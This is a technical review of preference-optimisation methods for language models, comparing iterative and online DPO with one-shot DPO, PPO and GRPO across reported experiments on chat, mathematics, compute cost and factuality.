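Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) report results less favourable to repeated rounds in *Sail into the Headwind*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the roughly 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, using a reward model to score the model's own answers. In one experiment, they split the prompts into three parts and used one part per round. In another, they trained for a single round on all the prompts. They ran both experiments with DPO, SimPO and their own method, POWER-DL, which is meant to stop a model from learning from unreliable preferences.

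| Win rate (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One round, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| POWER-DL, AlpacaEval 2 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| DPO, Arena-Hard | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 38.4 |
| SimPO, Arena-Hard | 28.7 | 28.9 | 32.6 | 26.8 |
| POWER-DL, Arena-Hard | 34.4 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 41.5 |

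The model started at 33.4% on AlpacaEval 2, where all scores are length-controlled, and 23.0% on Arena-Hard. Iterative DPO improved in every round, but the last round added only 0.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. All three methods scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 after one large round than after three small ones. On Arena-Hard, they scored higher after three small rounds, though by less than a point for DPO and POWER-DL.

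Rashidinejad and Tian don't compare the two experiments themselves, and the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. For the single round, they searched over several values of β and the learning rate and trained for up to three epochs, but it's unclear whether they tuned the three-round runs the same way. Still, the scores show why improvement over rounds is weak evidence that repetition itself helps. By the third round, the model has trained on three times as many prompts as in the first, and one-shot DPO on the model's own answers to all those prompts may do just as well.

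It isn't obvious why this result differs from the one in *AIPO*, since the rounds were of similar size. The new prompts that Mistral wrote each round may have helped, or Mistral may have had more room to improve.

### Could a weaker penalty explain the gain?

Some of the gain from repetition may come from the looser restraint that results from resetting the reference model each round. A simplified model in Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, makes the effect easy to calculate. A prompt is a list of numbers x, and an answer is a single number. The right answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with weights w\*, and the reward is minus the squared error. The policy starts with the wrong weights, w₀, and adds random noise with variance σ₀². If every round reaches its optimum and the next one uses the result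 as its reference, the weights after T rounds satisfy

w_T − w\* = β / (β + 2Tσ₀²) · (w₀ − w\*)

If β = 0.1 and σ₀² = 0.05, half of the original error remains after one round, a third after two and a quarter after three. With enough rounds, the error approaches zero, and Kim and colleagues present this as support for iterative training.

However, as with the earlier formula for an updated reference model, a single round with β divided by T would give the same result. When experiments compare several rounds with a single round at the same β, an effect that seems to come from repetition may therefore come from looser restraint.

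The equivalence depends on the training data covering every possible answer, which real data can't do. Kim and colleagues show that the DPO loss doesn't depend on what a policy does with answers outside the data, so two policies can have the same loss even if one gives a high probability to bad answers that no pair contains. A new round can reveal such answers because the model is now likely to produce them. This is probably the best theoretical reason to run more rounds, and it suggests that they should help most when the first round has changed the model a lot.

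Their experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model produced only small gains. In the first round, they replaced the chosen answers in UltraFeedback with the model's own samples that a reward model scored highest. In the second, they replaced the chosen answers again with new samples from the resulting model and continued training it.

| Comparison | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One round with improved answers, against DPO on the original data | 52.7 |
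| Two rounds, against one | 52.1 |
| Two rounds, against DPO on the original data | 58.6 |

A win rate of 52.1% is close to a tie, and it would take about 2,200 prompts to distinguish it from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures imply that two rounds should beat the original DPO model 54.8% of the time, but the measured rate was 58.6%. The gap may reflect noise, or preferences that a single score can't represent.

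### How much of the gain comes from the judge?

A loop often also benefits from a reward model trained on far more preference data than one-shot DPO gets. Zhang and colleagues removed this advantage in a comparison published in September 2026. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. A larger reward model, used in place of human judges, labelled the original pairs and scored the final answers, but it didn't label the new pairs in the loop.

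For that, they trained a separate preference model, also based on Pythia, on the same pairs that one-shot DPO used, so the loop had no extra information about what people prefer. Each of the three rounds used a third of the prompts, sampled eight answers per prompt, and paired the best with the worst.

| Method | Average win rate (%) | Reward gain over SFT | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
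| One-shot DPO | 63.3 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 0.16 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 1.20 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 1.71 | 2.67 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.39 | 1.55 |

Iterative DPO finished with a win rate 9.4 points higher than one-shot DPO's. The win rate averages comparisons with the SFT model's answers and with the chosen answers in the dataset. After one round, iterative DPO was far behind, but it had used only a third of the prompts and made about 25 updates, compared with about 73 for one-shot DPO.

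To test how much the judge mattered, the researchers repeated the loop with DPO's own implicit reward as the judge and got a final win rate of 66.8%. Repetition without a separate preference model therefore added 3.5 points to one-shot DPO's win rate, and the separate model added another 5.9. By this measure, more than 60% of the loop's advantage came from the better judge. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on Gemma, a separate reward model also beat the implicit reward.

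Zhang and colleagues think that DPO's implicit reward fits noise too easily. They trained two versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on randomly labelled pairs, one with DPO and the other as a separate preference model. The DPO version memorised the labels almost perfectly, and its loss on properly labelled pairs rose. The preference model performed at chance on both sets. A model that can't memorise accidental preferences is more likely to learn general ones.

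Their alternative to the loop, DP3O, brings the separate model's knowledge into a single round. Ordinary DPO treats every recorded preference as certain. DP3O replaces that certainty with a target

t = α + (1 − α) · p̂

where p̂ is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer is better, and α sets how much to trust the recorded label. The loss for a pair with implicit reward margin m is

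loss = −t · log σ(m) − (1 − t) · log( 1 − σ(m) )

With α = 1, this is ordinary DPO, and the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. With α = 0 and p̂ = 0.6, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41 and training reduces any margin above that, so pairs with a close preference change the model less than pairs with a clear one.

In the controlled experiment, DP3O closed half of the gap in win rate between one-shot and iterative DPO, and about a third of the gap in reward. Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, which better fits their larger test on Mistral-7B, where the two scored about the same. Using the soft targets in iterative DPO raised the win rate further, to 74.3%, so fresh answers and soft targets seem to be partly separate improvements.

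The advantage of repeated rounds also depends on how accurate the original labels are. When the researchers flipped 30% of them, iterative DPO's lead over one-shot DPO shrank from 9.4 points to 5.3. When they flipped 45%, one-shot DPO scored 37.6%, while iterative DPO scored 11.3% and got worse in every round. The preference model had learned little from such noisy labels, but iterative DPO still trained on its judgements as if they were certain.

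These models are small, and the preference model has the same Bradley–Terry form as the reward model that defines the right answers, which makes its task easier than judging real people's preferences. The shares of the gain that come from the judge and from repetition could be quite different elsewhere. In mathematics, for example, a verifier supplies the labels for both methods, and Lanchantin and colleagues still found a gain of about five points on Math500 from refreshing the generating model.

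### What targeting adds to the loop

SAI-DPO selects problems by topic and by the current model's pass rate. Its main baseline is also iterative, so comparing the two directly tests the effect of this selection. Rao and colleagues ran both methods for eight rounds, with the baseline drawing 20,000 random problems per round from the same pool. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on eight sets of mathematics problems, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

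| Average accuracy (%) | Before | Random problems | SAI-DPO | Gain from targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 26.9 | 28.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 40.4 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after SFT | 53.1 | 55.2 | 56.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 58.4 | 59.2 | 0.8 |

Targeting helped all four models. The standard deviation of the averages across seeds was at most 0.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to come from random variation between training runs. SAI-DPO also used fewer pairs in total than the baseline (48,000 compared with 67,000), which cut the time per round by about a quarter.

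The gains from selecting hard samples are smaller than the rise from the starting score to the score after repeated DPO on random samples, especially for the base version of Qwen2.5-Math. Because there was no one-shot DPO run, it is unclear how much of that rise came from DPO itself and how much from repeating it.

Two very small tests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems), also account for 55% to 76% of the total gain from targeting, depending on the model. On the other six tests, the average gain was about 1.0 point for Llama and base Qwen2.5-Math, 0.5 for Qwen2.5-Math after SFT, and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B.

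The largest single gain was 8.8 points on AMC 2023, or between three and four problems. Rao and colleagues sampled eight answers to each competition problem, which reduces noise from the randomness of the model's answers but not from the small number of problems. A model that can solve a quarter of all AIME-style problems would score below about 17% or above about 33% on a set of 30 about a third of the time. Comparing two methods on the same 30 problems removes some of this uncertainty, but running more seeds doesn't, because every seed uses the same problems.

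### Difficulty, topics and the hardest problems

The ablations, all on the base version of Qwen2.5-Math, show that choosing the hardest problems isn't enough. They also show how much the conclusions depend on AIME 2024, so the last column below gives the averages without it.

| Training data | Pairs | Average, eight tests | Average without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 67,000 | 52.0 | 56.7 |
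| The same hardest problems in every round | – | 50.1 | 52.7 |
| Topic targeting without difficulty | – | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| SAI-DPO, easiest half of pairs | 34,000 | 43.3 | 47.5 |
| SAI-DPO, hardest half | 34,000 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| SAI-DPO, hardest 70% (the full method) | 48,000 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| SAI-DPO, all solvable problems | 67,000 | 53.8 | 56.5 |

Training on only the hardest problems scored 50.1%, below random sampling. The set of problems stayed fixed throughout, so this result doesn't show that hard problems hurt when the loop measures difficulty again each round. Compared with random sampling, training on the hardest problems gained 12.3 points on AIME 2024 but lost 11.3 on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, and 5.6 on GSM8K. If the AIME result isn't noise, the model got better at competition problems and worse at more ordinary ones.

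Easy problems were clearly less useful than hard ones. Training on the easiest half of the pairs gave 43.3%, nearly nine points below the hardest half. But the hardest half did worse than the hardest 70%, so some moderately easy problems seem worth keeping. The hardest 70% also contained more pairs, which may account for part of its advantage.

Keeping all the solvable problems gave an average of 53.8%, almost the same as the full method's 53.7%. Rao and colleagues conclude that the easiest 30% contribute little, which would mean the final filter saves training time without improving accuracy. But the version with all solvable problems scored 34.3% on AIME 2024 and the full method only 23.7%, a difference of about three problems. On the other seven tests, the full method was ahead by an average of 1.4 points. Whether the filter improves accuracy or only saves time therefore depends on those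 few AIME problems.

Removing topic targeting cost 2.3 points, and removing the difficulty measure cost 1.2. Combined with the random baseline, these results allow a rough comparison of the two parts:

| | Without topic targeting | With topic targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Without the difficulty measure | 52.0 | 52.5 |
| With the difficulty measure | 51.4 | 53.7 |

Selecting by difficulty alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while selecting by topic alone did slightly better. Most of the gain appeared only when the method selected by both. This may be because selecting by difficulty alone concentrates training on a few kinds of problem, and the topic clusters keep the selection broad.

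The differences are too small to support a confident conclusion. The paper doesn't report how much the ablation scores vary between seeds, and some of its numbers are hard to reconcile. Removing only the pass rate, which is one part of the difficulty measure, lowered the score by 1.6 points, more than removing the whole measure did. The eight scores for topic targeting without difficulty average 52.8%, not the reported 52.5%. These discrepancies are about as large as some of the effects in question.

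The topic method is sensitive to the number of clusters. The full method scored 53.7% with 150 clusters, but only 52.1% with 50 and 52.3% with 250, which removed nearly all of its advantage over random sampling. Rao and colleagues report these comparisons on the same eight tests as the main results. If they also used those tests to choose the number of clusters, the reported gain is probably a little too high.

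Average accuracy also seemed to rise with the size of the model that labels the topics. It was 52.4% with seven billion parameters, 53.7% with 14 billion and 54.4% with 32 billion. But without AIME 2024, the last two averages are both 57.9%, so the gain from 14 to 32 billion came entirely from that benchmark's 30 problems.

Another experiment gives clearer support for targeting. When Rao and colleagues replaced DPO with plain fine-tuning on the model's correct answers, their selection method raised average accuracy from 47.1% to 50.1%. Accuracy improved on all eight tests, and the two competition tests accounted for only about a third of the gain. The choice of problems therefore seems to matter even without rejected answers.

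### Larger models and other subjects

Even after SAI-DPO, none of the four models scored above 25% on AIME 2024, while the larger Olmo 3 reached 78% on AIME 2025. A stronger model would solve many of the problems in the pool on every attempt, so a random sample would contain fewer usable ones and targeted selection might save more compute. But a stronger model would also need harder problems with reliable answers, which are scarcer. The experiments on small models don't show which effect would be larger.

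Rao and colleagues tested SAI-DPO only on mathematics and left programming and general tasks for later work. Other selection methods have had mixed results in those areas. DOTA reduced compute use on a mixture that included programming, but Oh and colleagues' entropy-based selection didn't help with chat.

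## How does iterative DPO compare with RLHF?

Iterative DPO and online RL both have a judge score fresh answers from the model, but DPO uses only which of two answers scored higher, while PPO and GRPO use the scores themselves. Comparing one-shot DPO with PPO therefore changes both the update rule and the freshness of the data. Much of the early argument about DPO and RLHF relied on such comparisons.

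### The 2024 dispute over PPO

In early 2024, DPO models did well on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT had been trained with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that DPO has a basic weakness. Suppose a reference model gives each of two answers a 50% chance and never produces a third, and the only preference pair favours the first answer over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, so a policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO can't reach this policy because its KL penalty for the third answer would be infinite.

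The proof depends on that zero probability, but a real language model gives every answer some probability. A reward model fitted to this one pair could also give the third answer any score, so PPO could in principle end up with the same bad policy. In practice, PPO differs from one-shot DPO in that the judge scores answers the policy has begun to favour, as it does in iterative DPO.

Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Code Llama 34B for programming.

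| Test | SFT | One-shot DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue, reward score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems (%) | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS, competition problems (%) | 3.9 | – | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| CodeContests, harder competition problems (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

On dialogue, PPO's lead over iterative DPO was small. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28%, with ties on the rest. On programming, iterative DPO made the model worse than it was after SFT.

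The programming result is weaker evidence against iterative DPO than it looks. PPO needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and no extra techniques, it scored 18.0% on the introductory problems, far below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batch and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised this to 44.4%. Iterative DPO had only five sampled programs per APPS problem, and used the dataset's solution as the chosen answer when none of the five passed. The SFT model solved about 4% of competition problems in five attempts, so most chosen answers at that level were probably off-policy.

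Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on five preference datasets, using the same data for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher over 11 tests. Its lead was largest in programming (2.9 points), but it did worse than DPO on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The comparison used only one-shot DPO, so PPO's small advantage may come from learning from new answers generated during training.

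### Meta's comparison of DPO and GRPO

The study by Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta comes closest to separating the effect of the update rule from the effect of data freshness. It included both the DPO runs with different refresh intervals (s updates) and fully online GRPO runs, all starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
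|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| One-shot DPO | 53.7 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, online DPO and GRPO score within 0.7 points of each other, much closer than either is to one-shot DPO. On this evidence, training on fresh answers matters far more than which of the two losses is used.

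The chat results are less consistent. Online DPO leads GRPO by almost eight points on AlpacaEval, a large gap compared with standard errors of about one point. The lead shrinks to about five points (60.1% against 55.0%) when GPT-4o is the judge, and the choice of judge also determines which method scores higher on Arena-Hard. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs, so the safest conclusion is that DPO did at least as well as GRPO overall.

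Lanchantin and colleagues gave GRPO a reasonably fair test. In mathematics, they tried groups of 4, 8 and 12 answers, which scored 55.7%, 58.1% and 57.6% on Math500, and reported the best result. But they made only one update per batch of answers, because they considered GRPO's handling of older samples theoretically unclear. Practitioners often make several updates per batch to save time. Combining the GRPO and DPO losses made no substantial difference.

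A further experiment, with online DPO only, mixed the two kinds of task. Training on chat alone lowered Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both together gave 57.3%, close to the 58.7% from mathematics alone, and raised Arena-Hard to 57.1%, compared with 50.4% from chat alone. The mixed run had 50,000 chat prompts rather than 1,000, which may explain part of the difference. Order mattered a great deal: a model trained on chat and then mathematics scored 54.7% on Math500, and one trained the other way round scored 33.3%. (The AlpacaEval scores for this experiment seem to include Arena-Hard figures copied from another table, so Arena-Hard is the safer guide.)

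### The instabilities Meta found

In the Meta study's online mathematics runs, answers became very short and less accurate unless the reference model was updated. This was probably because the model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones early in training, so the pairs rewarded brevity as well as correctness. In the chat runs, answers became too long, so checkpoints were chosen with an adjustment for length.

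DPO training also diverged without warning in some runs. The cause may lie in Adam, the standard optimiser, which scales each step roughly as

step = learning rate × average gradient / ( typical gradient size + ε )

If ε is tiny, Adam takes nearly full-sized steps even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. For a steady gradient of 0.00001, the step is 99.9% of the learning rate with ε = 10⁻⁸, but only 9% with ε = 10⁻⁴. Lanchantin and colleagues used the larger ε for mathematics. A larger ε slows learning, though a higher learning rate can make up for that.

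In mathematics, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of their variety, fell sharply under both online DPO and GRPO. Adding a term to the loss that rewards entropy did not keep entropy reliably stable at any strength tested. One-shot DPO showed no such fall, but its entropy was measured on answers from the original model, which would hide a fall. The chat runs lost less variety.

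### Online RL also skips the easiest and hardest prompts

If the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, DPO can't form a pair from them, and GRPO learns nothing from them because every answer's score equals the group's average. In Meta's mixed training run, roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch dropped out for this reason. Both methods therefore already select prompts by difficulty to some extent, and a hard-sample method has to add something beyond that.

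GRPO also weights the prompts that remain. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a pass rate p among K answers, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − p and each incorrect one −p. The sizes of the advantages add up to

total = 2 · K · p · (1 − p)

GRPO without standard-deviation scaling gives more weight to moderately hard prompts than to very hard ones. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's own reward. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the absolute scores for eight answers add up to 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when only one is. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cuts the ratio between these two cases from 2.3 to 1.5. Meta's DPO runs instead took one random pair from each usable prompt, whatever its pass rate. SAI-DPO keeps the hardest 70% of usable problems, which favours harder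 prompts more than either version of GRPO does.

### DPO-VP: similar scores for less compute?

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* that iterative DPO matched RL with much less computation. They trained their model, DPO-VP, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B over six rounds on 8,000 MATH problems, using a verifier to label answers as correct or incorrect. Progress had nearly stopped after three rounds, so they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for the next two and to 1.2 for the last. This produced more varied answers and some further improvement.

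The table compares DPO-VP with RL models built on the same base model. The GPU-hours are calculated from the reported hardware and times. The last column leaves out AMC23, a test with only 40 problems.

| Model | Training | GPU-hours | Average, five tests | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | – | 32.0 | 30.6 |
| DPO-VP | Iterative DPO | 72–84 (A800) | 48.2 | 43.4 |
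| PURE-VR | RL | about 190 (A100) | 47.7 | 44.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | PPO | about 1,150 (H100) | 46.9 | 43.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | PPO | – | 48.7 | 46.4 |
| GRPO-Zero | GRPO | – | 43.7 | 40.9 |

DPO-VP's average depends heavily on AMC23, where it solved 27 problems and both PURE-VR and SimpleRL-Zero solved 24. Without that test, its average falls behind PURE-VR's and is three points below SimpleRL-Zoo's. DPO-VP scored 74.8% on MATH500, below all four RL models in the table. MATH500 is the largest of the competition-style tests closest to its training data. The paper gives inconsistent averages for SimpleRL-Zero, 48.8 in the introduction and 46.9 in the results. "Comparable to RL" is fair for these particular models, but the scores don't show that DPO is better.

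The RL models came from other projects, and Tu and colleagues took some of the scores from those projects' reports. Differences in tuning and answer checking could easily change a score by a point or two. The base model also matters. In their one-round experiments, DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by as much as 7.3 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 1.1.

Iterative DPO seems to use less compute than RL, though how much less depends on the RL project. DPO-VP used less than half of PURE-VR's GPU-hours and about a fourteenth of SimpleRL-Zero's, and SimpleRL-Zero ran on faster chips. The gap between the two RL projects is larger than the gap between PURE-VR and DPO-VP, so much of the saving must come from engineering and the length of training. Sampling also took about 70% of each DPO round, and changing the loss would not remove that work. Tu and colleagues caution that DPO explores too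 little to keep improving in long, large-scale training, and suggest efficient RL as one way forward.

### Hard-sample DPO against PPO

In their SAI-DPO experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Rao and colleagues list a PPO model that averages 54.6% after training on 400,000 samples. SAI-DPO averages 53.7% with 48,000 samples, and iterative DPO on random problems averages 52.0%, so SAI-DPO closes about two-thirds of the gap to PPO. Rao and colleagues say their method doesn't surpass PPO, and attribute this to a limit on what offline algorithms can achieve.

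The sample counts make SAI-DPO look more efficient than it probably is. Its 48,000 samples are the pairs left after filtering. If it drew 20,000 problems in each of its eight rounds, as the random baseline did, and sampled eight answers to each, it generated 1.28 million answers. The random baseline's 67,000 usable pairs fit this assumption, since they would be about 42% of 160,000 problems. If PPO's 400,000 samples were single answers, as the paper's description suggests, SAI-DPO generated about three times as many answers as PPO and discarded most of them. It may still have been quicker to train, because it updated the model on far fewer answers.

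Rao and colleagues describe the environment, dataset and parameters as the same for all methods, but the PPO accuracy score comes from a checkpoint that another group released, so they could not control how that group tuned PPO or when it stopped training. A gap of 0.9 points between one downloaded model and an average over three runs is too small to establish that PPO is the stronger algorithm.

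### Cost, memory and ease of running

| | One-shot DPO | Iterative DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large networks trained during policy updates | Policy | Policy | Policy | Policy and value model |
| When the model generates answers | Before training, or never | Between rounds | During training | During training |
| Answers used per prompt | Usually 2 | Usually 2 | The whole group | One or more |
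| Judge needed during training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that updates in most DPO variants have a similar computing profile to supervised fine-tuning. Iterative DPO needs additional compute to sample answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a middle ground that uses fresh data and a reward model, as PPO does, but no value model. GRPO also has no value model, so DPO's memory advantage is smaller over GRPO than over PPO, and comes mainly from training on two answers per prompt instead of eight or more.

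Long rounds are also simpler to organise than fully online training. Meta's experiments used 32 H200 GPUs for training and another eight for sampling. Lanchantin and colleagues argue that refreshing the generating model less often should save time, but they don't report how much it saved.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) measured RL's extra compute directly by running many algorithms in one codebase. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K and one-shot DPO scored 49.1%, but GRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning and needed two GPUs instead of one. On the harder MATH test, GRPO scored 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. Li's explanation is that the choice of algorithm mattered most where scores depended on the format of the answer. On a model with half a billion parameters, GRPO did slightly worse than DPO and used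 around 46 times as much compute as the offline methods. One of Li's 20 DPO variants is labelled "Online DPO", but the experiment changed only the loss between variants, so it probably didn't test the effect of fresh sampling.

RL suits some rewards, such as program speed, better than iterative DPO does. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write fast programs by running them on real machines and rewarding their speed. GRPO can use the measured speeds directly, while a preference pair records only which program is faster, not by how much. The paper instead rejects DPO because it uses a fixed dataset, which is a weaker reason because it applies only to one-shot DPO.

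### What developers used in 2026

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), Mistral's report on its small open models, describes using DPO and RL in the same pipeline. Mistral trained the general chat models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using SFT and then online DPO. It trained the reasoning models using SFT, then GRPO on mathematics, programming and other tasks, and finally online DPO to improve their conversation. Olmo 3's developers instead ran one round of DPO before RL.

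For each prompt, Mistral's online DPO samples two answers from the current model, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss uses those probabilities as soft targets, much as in Zhang and colleagues' DP3O. An answer that loops endlessly automatically loses. Mistral's developers found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or offline DPO. Applied after GRPO, online DPO substantially improved the 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models on chat benchmarks. The smallest model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, but Mistral released the DPO-trained version because it did better in internal human evaluations.

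During GRPO, Mistral raised the maximum answer length from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens because the model was reaching the limit on hard problems. Lanchantin and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens in their experiments, and Rao and colleagues allowed 3,000. Iterative DPO's good results against RL therefore come from much shorter reasoning than developers now train for, and a single preference label is a much coarser signal for an 80,000-token answer. GRPO usually gives one reward per answer too, so it isn't obvious which method's performance would drop more with longer answers.

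*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also describes online DPO as an additional alignment step, in this case for a model that handles text and images. The model's developers stopped the stage early when scores levelled off. They report better alignment with no loss of reasoning ability, and the share of answers that never ended fell to 3.8%. Online DPO can penalise that fault whenever the model produces it, whereas a fixed dataset might contain no examples of it.

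## Does it make a model more factual and more reliable?

Most of the comparisons with RL used either the number of correct answers or a judge's preference between answers. Neither measure distinguishes between two models that each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, when one declines the other 50 and the other invents answers to them. Counting hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) separately from answers such as "I don't know" changes which training methods look good.

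### Mistakes and missing knowledge

A model asked which of two novelists was born first may recall both birth dates correctly but compare them wrongly. Because it has the facts it needs, some of its samples will be right. Training on a pair of right and wrong samples can fix this kind of error, much as it can fix errors in arithmetic.

Suppose the question is the birth month of an obscure botanist, and the model guesses all twelve months equally often. Eight samples have a 50% chance of including at least one correct guess, since 1 − (11/12)⁸ ≈ 0.50. The loop then has a usable pair with a lucky guess as the chosen answer. Because the pass rate is low, a method such as SAI-DPO would rank this question among the hardest and favour it, but training on the pair wouldn't help the model answer the same question about another botanist. If one of the samples is "I don't know" and the verifier marks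 it wrong, that sample can become the rejected answer, and DPO then directly trains the model to guess.

Taking the chosen answer from a dataset removes the luck, but it trains the model to state facts it doesn't know. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, among others, as evidence that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may increase hallucination. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later reported a result consistent with this. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on correct answers to factual questions, its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2% and its correct ones fell from 32.1% to 24.8% across four question sets, with no documents to consult. Unfamiliar facts probably aren't the whole explanation, because supervised training on factual questions also cut accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K from 83.0%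 to 16.3%, which looks like much broader damage.

### When is "I don't know" the better answer?

Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" scores a. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering pays only when

p > (1 + a) / 2

An ordinary verifier scores "I don't know" as wrong, so a, the reward for declining, is −1. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than declining if the guess has any chance of being right. With a = 0, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with GRPO at three values of a and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents supplied.

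| Score for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Correct (%) | "I don't know" (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | p = 25% | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 0 | p = 50% | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| +0.5 | p = 75% | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1. Raising it further reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points but correct answers by 6.1. Zero therefore seems a sensible default unless a wrong answer does far more harm than a missing one.

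A preference pair can't encode these numbers. It can only rank a correct answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. The threshold then depends on how the loop builds its pairs. If "I don't know" becomes the chosen answer only when every sample is wrong, the loop will treat many lucky guesses as knowledge. One of the baselines in *TruthRL* uses a very strict version of this rule for supervised training, and labels a question as beyond the model's knowledge only if none of 256 samples is correct. If the model spread its guesses evenly across the months, all 256 guesses at the botanist's birth month would be wrong only about twice in ten billion tries, so the rule would treat the month as something the model knows. Preferring "I don't know" whenever the pass rate is below 50% would be closer to the neutral score, and a loop that already measures pass rates could do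 this without extra sampling.

### When the preferred answer is false

Preference data can also teach a model to give false answers to questions it can answer correctly. A model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" in one sample and give a more elaborate answer naming Sydney in another. A judge who prefers confident, fuller answers may choose Sydney. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate F-DPO, which adds a factuality label to every answer.

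F-DPO first swaps the two answers in any pair whose chosen answer is false and whose rejected answer is factual. It then changes the loss to

loss = −log σ( β · (g − λ · d) )

Here g is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. The label difference d is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual, and 0 if both answers have the same label. In the main experiments λ = 100.

The size of λ matters because of how DPO weights pairs. At β = 0.1, an ordinary pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 by the time g reaches 22. Under F-DPO, a pair that contrasts a true answer with a false one starts with a weight of almost 1 and still has it when g is 22, long after ordinary DPO would have shifted weight to other pairs. F-DPO therefore emphasises factual errors whether or not the pair is hard for the model.

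The experiments used 45,000 pairs, some containing hallucinations that a language model had inserted into correct answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination.

| Hallucination rate (%) | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
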